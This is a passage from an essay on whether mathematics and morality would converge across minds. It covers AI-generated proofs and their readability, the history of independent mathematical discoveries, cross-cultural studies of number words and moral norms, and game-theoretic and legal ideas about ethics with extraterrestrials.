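Gowers (2026), also a Fields medalist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis, but rejects the claim that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, others solve problems in order to understand, and he thinks the field has benefited from having both. He accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, trying to prove Fermat's last theorem, he wrote down the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next row was always 6. For fourth powers, the repeated number is 24. He never reached Fermat's theorem this way, but he understood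 the subject far better when a teacher later introduced it.

The worry that humans won't understand mathematics produced by computers is older than language models. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, cite a 2016 result about triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. We can color every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue without making any such triple a single color, but we can't do this up to 7,825. The computer's certificate for this takes up about 200 terabytes, and nobody can explain in a sentence why the limit falls there. Yu and Jia warn that mathematics could survive only as an "extraterrestrial artifact", correct but impossible for humans to understand. They propose that every proof should come with a version short enough for its reader to check and faithful enough to the full proof to be worth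 checking, but they concede that some proofs may have no such version.

AI might help with this too, since a system that can find a proof may also be able to explain or shorten it. A few cases are encouraging. Early in 2026 two AI systems proved another Erdős problem, number 728, in Lean, and Moradifam reports that a mathematician then translated the proof into an ordinary readable argument. Gamburd describes how Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge and machine assistance on related fluid equations, explained the main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

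The Riemann proof is a harder case. Alpöge warned that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Gamburd thinks such proofs will become more common, because developers reward a model when the proof-checker accepts its proof, whether or not anyone can read it. Developers could change this training, though they would need a way to measure clarity.

If another civilization sent us a proof in a language like Lean, we could in principle check it in the same way. We would know their theorem was true without learning what they found interesting about it.

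### A student of human mathematics

AI is weak evidence that mathematics is universal, because it learned mathematics from us. Language models learn our definitions, notation and opinions about which theorems are deep from their training text, and the proof checkers used to reward them rely on axioms that humans selected.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes illustrates the difficulty. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their work on related equations hours before OpenAI's announcement. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their unusual approach after word of it had spread, and that OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Even if OpenAI's model had no access to it, the resemblance is weak evidence that every mind would approach the problem this way, because both efforts drew on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

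The Riemann hypothesis may soon provide a slightly better comparison. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. If both proofs hold up, experts can check whether they rest on the same idea. The comparison would still be limited, because the two men and Claude all learned from the same literature.

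Differences between AI and human mathematics are more informative than agreement. Heath's translation of Euclid is out of copyright and easy to find online, so the three models were almost certainly trained on it. They could have reproduced Euclid's proofs but often did something else. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, expects AI systems to fill in the mathematics reachable from what humans already know, and suspects that some new definitions and viewpoints will lie outside it. If a system did go well outside it, we would learn that human mathematics leaves out things another mind could find natural.

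### Starting from the axioms alone

A system that had never seen human mathematics would provide much better evidence. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed the AlphaZero Test, named after a program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. As Gamburd describes it, researchers would give a prover no outside data or theory and ask it whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true. This 1916 conjecture concerns how fast a certain sequence of whole numbers can grow. Pierre Deligne, one of the twenty-five signatories, proved it in the 1970s using a large body of abstract geometry. Sarnak expects the prover to fail on this conjecture and on most theorems whose proofs depend on such theories. If it succeeded, we could examine whether it had built something like the geometry Deligne used or found a proof that didn't need it.

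AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, is partly independent of human mathematics. It learned geometry, including tricks such as which extra point to add to a diagram, from about a hundred million computer-generated theorems, without studying human proofs. That makes it better evidence on this question than any language model trained on textbooks. It solved 25 of 30 problems taken from mathematical olympiads. But its designers wrote the rules of deduction and decided which kinds of points and lines it could draw, and people posed the problems.

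The rules of chess also determine who has won, whereas Peano's axioms do not determine which theorems are worth having. Lenat's program AM rediscovered prime numbers using his own rules about what is interesting. A fairer experiment would give several systems the axioms in different formal languages, along with different goals, such as proving as many statements as possible in a limited time or making their proofs as short as possible. Researchers could then look at the definitions each system introduced for its own use. If primes appeared under most of the goals, that would be evidence that the concept does not depend on human taste, and if they appeared only under goals like Lenat's, it would be evidence that it does.

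## Did separate human cultures converge on morals as they did on mathematics?

Human history provides a rough test of whether separate groups arrive at the same ideas. Several societies developed mathematics with little or no contact, and every known society has moral norms, rules of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. Historians can often date a mathematical idea and ask who could have copied it from whom, but anthropologists usually know only which moral norms a society has, not when or how it got them.

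### Numerals and zero

In place-value notation, the value of a digit depends on its position, so the 2 in 205 means two hundred. Babylonian scribes used such a system by about 2000 BC, in base 60. They wrote 61 as a sign for 60 followed by a sign for 1. The number 3,601 (one 3,600, no 60s and one 1) looked the same except for a gap, and scribes did not regularly mark the gap until the last few centuries BC. Chinese officials calculated in base 10 with rods on a board, leaving a space empty for zero. Indian mathematicians also used base 10, and in 628 Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero as a number.

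The Maya of Central America wrote numbers in base 20, with a dot for one, a bar for five and a shell for zero. They wrote 409 as a dot (one 400) above a shell (no 20s) above the sign for nine. In dates, the third place counted 360s instead of 400s, to fit the calendar. The oldest surviving dates in this system come from the Maya's neighbors in the first century BC.

The Maya case is the best evidence of convergence. The ancestors of the Maya left Asia many thousands of years before anyone wrote numerals, and archaeologists have found no sign of later contact that could have brought them the idea. Contact is harder to rule out elsewhere. Indian astronomers learned from Greek ones in the early centuries AD, and the Greeks wrote fractions in the Babylonian base 60 with a sign for an empty place. In the eighth century Gautama Siddha, an astronomer of Indian descent, described the Indian dot for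 zero in a Chinese book.

### From right triangles to infinite series

In a right-angled triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. A Babylonian tablet from about 1800 BC gives numbers from fifteen such triangles, one of which has sides of 119, 120 and 169. Indian manuals for building altars, the earliest from perhaps 800 to 500 BC, state the same rule in terms of the diagonal of a rectangle. Chinese textbooks compiled by about the first century AD use it to solve practical problems.

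Whether these count as one discovery depends on what we compare, because a list of examples, a general rule and a proof are different things, even when they concern the same fact.

In 1983 the mathematician B. L. van der Waerden argued that the whole tradition had a single source. Part of the case rests on shared details that the mathematics doesn't require. In a Chinese textbook problem, a bamboo ten feet high has snapped so that its tip touches the ground three feet from the base, and the student must find the height of the break. Indian textbooks contain the same problem with different measurements. This looks like borrowing, although bamboo grows in both countries. Ideas could also have travelled between Babylon and India from the late sixth century BC, when the Persian Empire ruled Babylon and part of the Indus valley.

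The next case involves a longer chain of reasoning. In the fourteenth century Madhava, an astronomer in what is now the Indian state of Kerala, found that π/4 equals the endless sum 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + 1/9 and so on. Later members of his school credited him with it, and around 1530 one of them wrote out a proof. In Europe, James Gregory found a more general series that includes this one in 1671, and Gottfried Leibniz found the sum for π/4 a few years later. The sum approaches π/4 very slowly, and its first five terms give π as about 3.34. The Kerala mathematicians added a correction that depends on the number of terms, which improves this estimate to 3.1417.

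Jesuits worked in Kerala from the sixteenth century, so some historians have suggested that missionaries carried the series to Europe. Nobody has found a letter or manuscript that shows this. The Kerala school wanted better astronomical tables, while Leibniz was looking for general ways to find areas under curves.

The clearest match is between Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland, who both wanted formulas for sums of powers. The sum of the first n squares is n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6, and the sum of the first n fourth powers is n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30. The final coefficients, 1/6 and −1/30, belong to a sequence that continues 1/42, −1/30, 5/66, and anyone who knows the sequence can write down the formula for any power. Seki's pupils published his account in 1712, four years after his death, and Bernoulli's nephew published Bernoulli's in 1713, eight years after his. Neither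 man could have read the other's book, and Japan then limited its trade with Europeans to the Dutch on one small island. Both used the triangle of numbers that Europeans name after Pascal, which Chinese mathematicians had known since the eleventh century, so they may have had a distant common source. But −1/30 does not appear in the triangle, and nobody would arrive at it by guessing.

Historians noticed these cases because they matched. Nobody has taken a representative sample of societies and counted how many reached each result, and many societies had no exact numbers.

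### Peoples with few number words

*Numeral Systems Across Languages Support Efficient Communication* sorts a deliberately varied sample of 30 languages by their number words. Six have only approximate number words, eighteen have exact words up to a limit, and six have rules for forming number words indefinitely.

The Pirahã, a few hundred people in the Brazilian Amazon, are at the bottom of this range. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon showed Pirahã adults a row of batteries and asked them to lay out a row to match. They did well with two or three, but made more mistakes as the number grew. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues repeated the task with spools of thread and rubber balloons. People matched visible rows of up to ten almost perfectly, but made mistakes when the researchers hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a can. The researchers also took spools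 away from a group of ten and asked how many were left. Some used the word linguists had translated as "one" when there were still six, so it probably means something like "few".

In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found that Pirahã in another village made mistakes even when the rows were visible. They suspected that people in the 2008 study had benefited from earlier attempts to teach them number words. But Daniel Everett reported that no adult had learned to count to ten in eight months of evening lessons, and *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* cites him for the claim that the Pirahã could not add 1 + 1.

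The Mundurukú, also in Brazil, have words for one to about four, and above that, according to *Finger-Counting and Numerical Structure*, they speak of a handful. Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues tested 55 of them in 2004. The Mundurukú were about as good as French speakers at judging whether two clouds of dots together outnumbered a third, with up to 80 dots. In another task, they watched some dots go into a can and some come out, then had to say or show how many remained. They did much worse than the French when the starting number was above about four, even though the answer was always zero, one or two, which they could express in words or pictures. This is what we would expect of people who rely on the approximate number sense that humans share with many animals.

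People can keep track of exact numbers without words for them. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes Australian children who speak Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages that lack words for large exact numbers. They used spatial arrangements to do as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. But the Tsimane' of Bolivia could match quantities exactly only about as far as they could count.

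So exact number appears to be a cultural invention that people can do without or learn from others. Speakers of the Pano languages of Amazonia have coined new expressions for quantities and borrowed Spanish numerals as their economic ties have grown, according to *Making up numbers in Pano languages*. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) found that the Awetý count to twenty, not just to five or ten as earlier researchers had reported.

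### Seven cooperative morals

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morals are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

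The researchers used an archive of anthropologists' reports on 60 societies, selected to represent the world's regions. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, then coded whether each presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favorable. The exception was from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated.

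*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each moral. The table shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each moral.

| Moral | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by computer | All 256, by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
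| Bravery | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The computer's figures are too high, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement between its coding of paragraphs and the hand coding was only 0.08 to 0.25. It flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, while the human coders found 138. It also counted generosity as bravery. Since Curry worked on both studies and the word lists came from his theory, the second study is more an extension of the first than an independent check.

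The figure of 961 out of 962 is also partly a result of the method. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval. If nobody had written about fairness in a society, the researchers treated this as missing information, not as a counterexample. They have a reasonable argument for this, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also showed more of the seven morals. But *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind have systematic gaps.

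The theory can also absorb exceptions, because it allows people to disapprove of cooperation that gets in the way of some greater cooperation. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thieves as a case where boldness outweighed respect for property. Spot checks in the larger study found more such cases. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses, and on the Pacific island of Wogeo, relatives laughed off young men's thefts from another village's gardens as proof of their virility. The !Kung San of southern Africa attached no value to fighting and honored healers instead. In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory. He knew utilitarians who denied that kin have special moral weight, and anarchists who rejected deference. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are outliers.

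Cooperation also may not cover all of morality. Bloom pointed to rules about sex and the treatment of corpses, and Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the Hindu prohibition on killing cows. The main rival theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, doesn't seem to fit everyone either. *Unearthing the Foundations* tested it using pictures among the Hadza, Datoga and Iraqw of Tanzania and did not consistently find these five divisions. People may share many moral judgments without grouping them as researchers do.

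### Accidents and intentions

Surveys of approval don't measure how people judge particular cases. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, including the Hadza, the Himba of Namibia, villagers on Yasawa in Fiji, and residents of Los Angeles. In the stories, someone hit another person, took a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. Some listeners heard that the act was deliberate or that the person had a motive, and others heard that it was an accident or that the person had a reason not to do it. Everyone then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

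Overall, a deliberate or motivated act had five times the odds of being judged one point more harshly on a five-point scale. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. It was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. On Yasawa and among the Himba, intentions made no significant difference overall, even though poisoning a well was the most harmful act in the set.

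The societies agreed on other details. In a second set of stories, all ten judged a blow much less harshly if the person struck in self-defense or to reach a bucket of water to put out a fire. None excused someone who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that it would toughen him up.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber wrote in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One limit is the sample size, since with about 32 people per society, a comparison within any one story has roughly 16 on each side. The stories may also have struck some listeners as odd. Yasawans discourage speculation about what others are thinking, so a narrator who says an act was accidental is claiming to know something a neighbor normally would not.

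Later work suggests that Yasawans can weigh intentions but usually don't. In 2019 Rita McNamara and colleagues found that Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. After the researchers prompted them to think about thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents. Similarly, Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who expect disaster to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related, yet understand very well that the couple were not to blame.

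### Is it the same discovery?

Shared morals are more widespread than shared mathematics. Curry's 60 societies include the Yanoama of Amazonia, who have recognizable morals although their traditional number words are roughly "one", "two" and "many". Most of the 60 did not invent place-value notation. But breadth alone does not show convergence, because all living humans descend from people who lived in Africa, and a norm those people already had would be found everywhere today if nobody had abandoned it. Choosing societies far apart reduces the risk of recent borrowing, but it can't remove a common inheritance. Historians know that Babylonian scribes at first had no sign for an empty place and later adopted one, but nobody can date the discovery that one should help one's brother.

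The shared mathematics is also far more specific than the shared morals. Curry's coders could record only approval or disapproval, whereas Seki and Bernoulli both arrived at −1/30 when they could have arrived at any number. A fair comparison should match the level of detail, so "helping kin is good" should be compared with something like "it is useful to know how many". A Bernoulli number is more like a precise moral rule, such as what a man owes his brother's widow, and societies differ a great deal on such rules. Curry and colleagues found respect for property in nine societies out of ten, but who could own what varied considerably, including whether people could own one another.

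Where precise moral rules do match, borrowing is often the more likely explanation. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi and the biblical book of Exodus both demand an eye for an eye, and Exodus was written in a region that had known Mesopotamian law for centuries. The golden rule is a better candidate for independent discovery. Around 500 BC, Confucius taught that people should not do to others what they do not want done to themselves. About five centuries later in Jerusalem, Rabbi Hillel taught nearly the same thing, and there is no sign that he had heard of Confucius. Their teachings agree, but the rule is less definite than a theorem because what it requires depends on what each person wants. Someone who likes blunt criticism could follow it and offend a neighbor who hates it.

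### Lists and rankings

Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly societies held their seven values or how they settled conflicts between them. Their impression was that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before group, and others put group before family. Some insisted on revenge, while others gave it up to keep the peace. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher David Wong cited a disagreement within the Confucian tradition. Confucius thought that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

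There is some evidence that different cultures rank wrongs similarly. The supplement by Curry and colleagues cites a study in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, Yugoslavia and the United States that found general agreement on the relative seriousness of various offenses. But all six were modern states with courts and written laws. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015), which included small-scale societies, found that people condemned a wrong less if it had happened far away or long ago, or if someone in authority had approved of it.

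Mathematicians don't agree on priorities either. The Maya developed large numbers for calendars, and the Kerala school developed series for astronomy. But these priorities don't conflict, since someone who cares about calendars can accept every theorem about triangles. In ethics, the answer depends on how people rank their values, so two people who value both family and honesty may still disagree about whether to report the father.

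### How much does human nature explain?

Shared human nature explains some of the agreement in both morals and mathematics. Counting in tens or twenties probably comes from our fingers and toes, and the Mundurukú and the French share a sense of rough quantity. But neither our fingers and toes nor this sense leads to exact arithmetic by itself, or the Pirahã and the Mundurukú would have it too.

It could account for much more of the moral agreement, though the most direct evidence for inborn morals has weakened. In 2007, researchers at Yale reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill over one that pushed it down. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, found no such preference, with about 49% of the infants choosing the helper. The preference may be weaker than the first studies suggested, develop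 later, or not exist.

Even without inborn morals, humans everywhere face similar problems. They raise children who are helpless for years, own things that others might take, and depend on neighbors who could cheat them. Morals also vary with conditions. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups with money and trade between communities gave more prominence to trust and to moral rules that apply to everyone, not only to one's own people. The link may be partly causal, but the evidence for that is tentative. Trade also appears to have pushed the Pano languages toward exact numbers, and the scribes of Mesopotamia and Egypt used their arithmetic for taxes and commerce. Commerce may encourage people to count exactly and to deal fairly with strangers. Traders in different places who calculate correctly will get the same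 total, but they may still disagree about what price is fair.

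## Would extraterrestrial civilizations have moral norms like ours?

Every society in Curry's survey was human, so all of them had the same two sexes and long childhoods. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin considered how morality might differ without such shared conditions by imagining people raised exactly as hive bees are. Worker bees, which are unmated females, kill their brothers, and queens kill daughters who could become rival queens. Darwin had hardly any doubt that unmarried women raised this way would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and that no one would think of interfering.

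Darwin expected intelligent bees to have a conscience and a concept of duty, though their duties would differ from ours. Social animals have lasting instincts to stay with their companions and help them, while desires such as hunger are strong but brief. An animal that could remember its past would notice when it had neglected a companion to satisfy a passing desire, and would regret it. Once animals could speak, the opinion of the group would strengthen the feeling. He concluded that any animal with strong social instincts and a roughly human intellect would inevitably develop a moral sense, though not necessarily ours.

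The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had limited theirs by killing infant girls. Others doubt that such a species could exist. According to Utopia or Dystopia's *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?*, the philosopher Erik Wielenberg traces human morality partly to our long childhood, which requires parents to stay together and other adults to help. He thinks social insects are too different from us for anyone to judge whether an intelligent version is possible. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Darwin that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that evolution could not have produced a radically different one.

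### Morals and reproduction

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse's 1985 essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" raises the question of how far moral norms depend on how a species reproduces. Many fish release eggs and sperm into the water, and an intelligent species that did the same would not have intercourse, so no one could force it on another. In Ursula Le Guin's novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*, the inhabitants of the planet Gethen have only one sex and reproduce during a kind of cyclical heat, so their rules about sex could hardly be the same as ours.

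But a norm may depend on reproduction less than it seems to. Male mallards and scorpion flies force females to mate. According to a book review published by the bookseller Powell's, the leading journals of animal behavior had rejected the word "rape" for this by the 1980s because it hides conspicuous differences between humans and other animals. A rapist overrides someone's decision about their own body, which is wrong whether or not the victim could become pregnant. Aliens who made their own decisions and suffered when others overrode them could have a similar norm, however they reproduced.

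Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, expect much less agreement. They think an alien species could regard cannibalism, incest, or the killing of parents as highly moral, and that nobody could translate one species' ethical code into another's. In their view, natural selection gave humans inborn tendencies to learn some responses more easily than others. For example, children raised in close contact until about age six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to each other later. Researchers found this even among unrelated children raised together in Israeli kibbutzim. Inbreeding causes disease, so this inhibition was useful to our ancestors, and Ruse and Wilson think incest taboos grew out of it. A species that inbreeding did not harm would probably have no such taboo.

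This explains norms about incest better than it explains norms about cooperation. Ruse and Wilson themselves trace human cooperation to kin selection, in which genes spread by causing their bearers to help relatives, and to reciprocal altruism, in which individuals help others who are likely to help them in return. Both mechanisms could also operate in species that did not evolve from apes on a savanna.

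### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping a relative. A gene that causes such help spreads if

r × b > c.

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for human brothers and sisters and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman has one fewer child because she helps her brother, and he has three more as a result. Then r × b is 1.5, greater than c, which is 1, so the gene spreads. If she helps a cousin instead, r × b is only 3/8, and the gene becomes rarer.

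Hamilton's rule applies to any beings that inherit traits, whether or not they use DNA. But the behavior it favors depends on how they reproduce. Suppose that children on some planet had three parents, each of whom had three sets of genes and passed on one. Full siblings would have a relatedness of 1/3, so selection would favor having one fewer child to help a brother only if he had more than three extra children as a result, compared with more than two for humans.

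Hamilton's rule also helps to explain Darwin's bees. Male bees, or drones, come from unfertilized eggs, so a worker's relatedness to her brother is only 1/4. More importantly, by autumn there are few young queens left for him to mate with. A worker who drives him out loses almost no nieces, and the honey he would have eaten helps the colony survive the winter. The same rule that favors loyalty between human brothers and sisters favors killing brothers in a hive. Even if it holds on every planet with life, the family duties it produces may be very different.

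### Keeping a bargain

A technological civilization can't be based on kinship alone if the people who build its radio telescopes are mostly unrelated. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation between unrelated individuals. Two traders each choose whether to be honest or to cheat. If both are honest, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets 0.

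If they trade only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Against an honest trader, cheating earns 5 instead of 3, and against a cheat it earns 1 instead of 0. So two traders who care only about their own points will both cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been honest.

Now suppose they have a chance p of meeting again after each round, and each threatens to cheat forever if the other cheats once. They will play N = 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, counting the first.

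- A trader who is always honest gets 3 points a round, or 3N in all.
- A trader who cheats immediately gets 5 points, then 1 point in each of the remaining N − 1 rounds, or N + 4 in all.

On average, honesty earns 3N points and cheating earns N + 4, so honesty does at least as well when N is at least 2, which requires p to be at least one-half. When p is exactly one-half, both strategies earn 6 points. When p is 0.9, there are ten rounds on average, and honesty earns 30 points against 14 for cheating. When p is 0.2, honesty earns 3.75 and cheating earns 5.25. Waiting a few rounds before cheating doesn't change the comparison, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same in every round.

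Permanent retaliation is risky because one accident can end the trade for good. In computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 with these payoffs, the most successful program was honest at first and then copied the other player's previous move. This threat is milder, so it deters cheating only if the chance of another round is at least two in three.

These calculations don't depend on what the traders are made of. We can therefore expect beings to return favors, punish cheats and protect partners whose future help they need, if they meet repeatedly, remember one another and can withhold cooperation. Some of the morals found in most human societies, such as reciprocity, fit this prediction.

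But the mathematics does not guarantee that they will cooperate. If each trader expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being honest, so a society of cheats is stable too. An unfair bargain can also last. Suppose one trader is always honest and the other cheats every second round. The honest one averages 1.5 points a round and the other 4. If the honest one rebels and both then cheat forever, each gets only 1 point a round. With a 90% chance of another round, the honest trader does better by accepting the unfair deal. Aliens could therefore keep their agreements scrupulously and still live in a society of masters and servants.

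### Beings outside the bargain

Cooperation in this game depends on the threat of retaliation. If one side is too weak to retaliate, the other scores more by cheating, 5 points a round instead of 3, no matter how many rounds they play. Farm animals are in roughly this position, since they cannot punish humans for how we treat them. We could be in it too. *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations* (Freitas, 1977) reports a general view that any aliens we meet will probably be either much more advanced than we are or far less so.

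Extraterrestrials are also unlikely to meet us often. Darwin thought that animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community, not for their whole species. Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014) suggests that ancestral humans probably killed members of rival kin groups, and that this helped shape our evolution. In *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*, the journalist Robert Wright warns that natural selection produces organisms prone to "belligerent self-interest", and he presumes that it also created any other intelligent species.

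Some people do extend moral concern to strangers who can do nothing for them. Wright cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who pointed out that citizens of Greek city-states once treated those of other Greek city-states as subhuman. Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* describes students who were asked whether scientists could have killed and dissected E.T., the alien in the film, for interesting research. All said no. But the students had seen E.T. express feelings very like their own, and the article acknowledges that we might not be able to tell whether real aliens could suffer.

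A species of clones might not need a bargain. Its members would have a relatedness of 1, so selection would favor helping another whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost. The cells of a human body are nearly clones of one another, and most of them help the body reproduce without producing eggs or sperm themselves. Clones might therefore never develop promises or a sense of fairness, although they would need some defense against selfish mutants, as our bodies need defenses against cancer.

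Rovelli's fluid mind, the only inhabitant of its planet, would have nobody to bargain with. Its closest equivalent to a partner would be its later self, which could never retaliate against its earlier one, so the threat of punishment would give it no reason to look after its own future. Freitas mentions a related possibility, antlike creatures that develop technology as a group although no individual has independent intelligence. If we made an agreement with such a group, it would be hard to say who had made the promise.

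Hamilton's rule also doesn't apply to engineered minds unless they reproduce and compete. Their designers could have made them loyal to strangers or indifferent to their own survival.

### Treating aliens as they wish

If we can't rely on aliens to share our norms, we will need rules that both sides can accept. In 1956 the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed such rules, which he called *metalaw*, at a space congress in Rome. Time magazine reported his warning that the golden rule might not work with "sapient beings different in kind". Treating others as we would like them to treat us could harm or destroy beings with different needs. Haley proposed treating them as they wish to be treated instead.

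Haley was also thinking about relations between humans. *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a preprint on the history of his idea, connects it with Cold War disputes over satellites. Many nations claimed sovereignty over the air above their territory without a fixed upper limit, which could have prevented satellites from passing overhead. Haley argued that humans should use space only in ways that harmed no other intelligent creature, and this supported his case for limiting these claims. He compared extraterrestrials to the peoples the Spanish conquered in the Americas, whose rights some Spanish jurists had defended.

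Haley allowed humans to land on an inhabited planet only if the landing would injure neither side and the inhabitants had invited them. He thought it would be better to destroy humanity than to break these rules.

The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan published a longer list in 1970, starting from Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that could hold for everyone. In order of priority, and in simpler words, his rules are:

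1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if doing so would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent species have equal rights in principle.
4. Every species may determine its own affairs.
5. Species must avoid harming one another.
6. Every species has a right to its own living space.
7. Every species may defend itself against harm.
8. Preserving one species is more important than developing another.
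9. Whoever causes damage must repair it.
10. Species must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another species is an ethical duty, not a legal one.

Rule 2 contradicts Haley, who would have sacrificed humanity rather than break his own rule. Rules 7, 9 and 10 are close to what the repeated prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect. Rule 3 is more ambitious, since natural selection gives the strong little reason to treat the weak as equals. Freitas later complained that such lists reflect the "essentially simian psychology of man".

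Haley's rule is hard to follow when we don't know what the aliens want. As Freitas points out, we would have to interact with them to find out, and the interaction might damage their society. Haley hoped to learn their wishes by radio before anyone traveled, but he also listed radio waves and human ideas among the things that might affect other creatures. Under a strict reading, the Arecibo message already violated his rule, because nobody had asked its recipients whether they wanted it. Members of a species might also disagree. If one nation invited visitors and its neighbors did not, the visitors could not tell from the rule what to do.

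Haley's rule can cause problems even when each side knows what the other wants. In *Metalaw*, the legal scholar Michael Bohlander (2021) adapts an example about a war in which humans and aliens are allies. The aliens customarily enslave and eat those they defeat, and would be offended if the humans did not join in. Under Haley's rule, the humans must respect this wish, but the aliens must also respect the humans' wish not to take part, so each side has to give way to the other. Bohlander concludes that the commands cancel out and that the parties would have to negotiate a compromise.

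The defeated beings also have wishes, and if they count as intelligent, the rule protects them. Humans would then have good reason to refuse, but they could not satisfy everyone, and the rule does not specify whose wishes matter most. Fasan's list does not provide a court either. Bohlander warns that a species could justify exterminating another by combining the right to defend itself with the priority given to preserving a species.

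### Must old civilizations be peaceful?

Some writers think we need not worry much, because violent civilizations destroy themselves. Lemarchand argues that a society with advanced technology and poor morals is "dynamically unstable" and will wipe itself out, perhaps within 100,000 to a million years. Societies that survive will have learned to live together, and he expects them to extend the same goodwill to other planets. They might leave younger civilizations to develop in their own way, or withhold technical knowledge that those civilizations could use to destroy themselves.

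The first step of this argument is reasonable. If a civilization has a 1% chance of destroying itself in any century, its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%, and of lasting 100,000 years about one in 23,000. If we ever detect a very old civilization, it has probably found a way to reduce that risk.

Kindness is only one way to do that. A ruler could prevent war by watching everyone, or a civilization could spread over so many planets that no single war could end it. Ruse's *Klaatu Barada Nikto* (2015) retells the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, in which other worlds have put themselves under the power of robots that enforce peace. The robots will destroy humanity if it does not behave. That peace depends on the threat of retaliation and is not evidence of any particular sympathy for humans.

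Freitas gives a better reason to expect peaceful behavior toward strangers. A society that attacks every alien ship it meets will eventually attack a stronger one and be destroyed. This should discourage reckless attacks, but a careful aggressor could spy on its neighbors and attack only the weak ones. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that natural selection among civilizations might work against the weak, because on Earth societies with inferior technology had always collapsed when they met more advanced ones. Survival is also poor evidence of virtue. Ruse, criticizing social Darwinism, notes that venereal disease thrives while the great apes are close to extinction.

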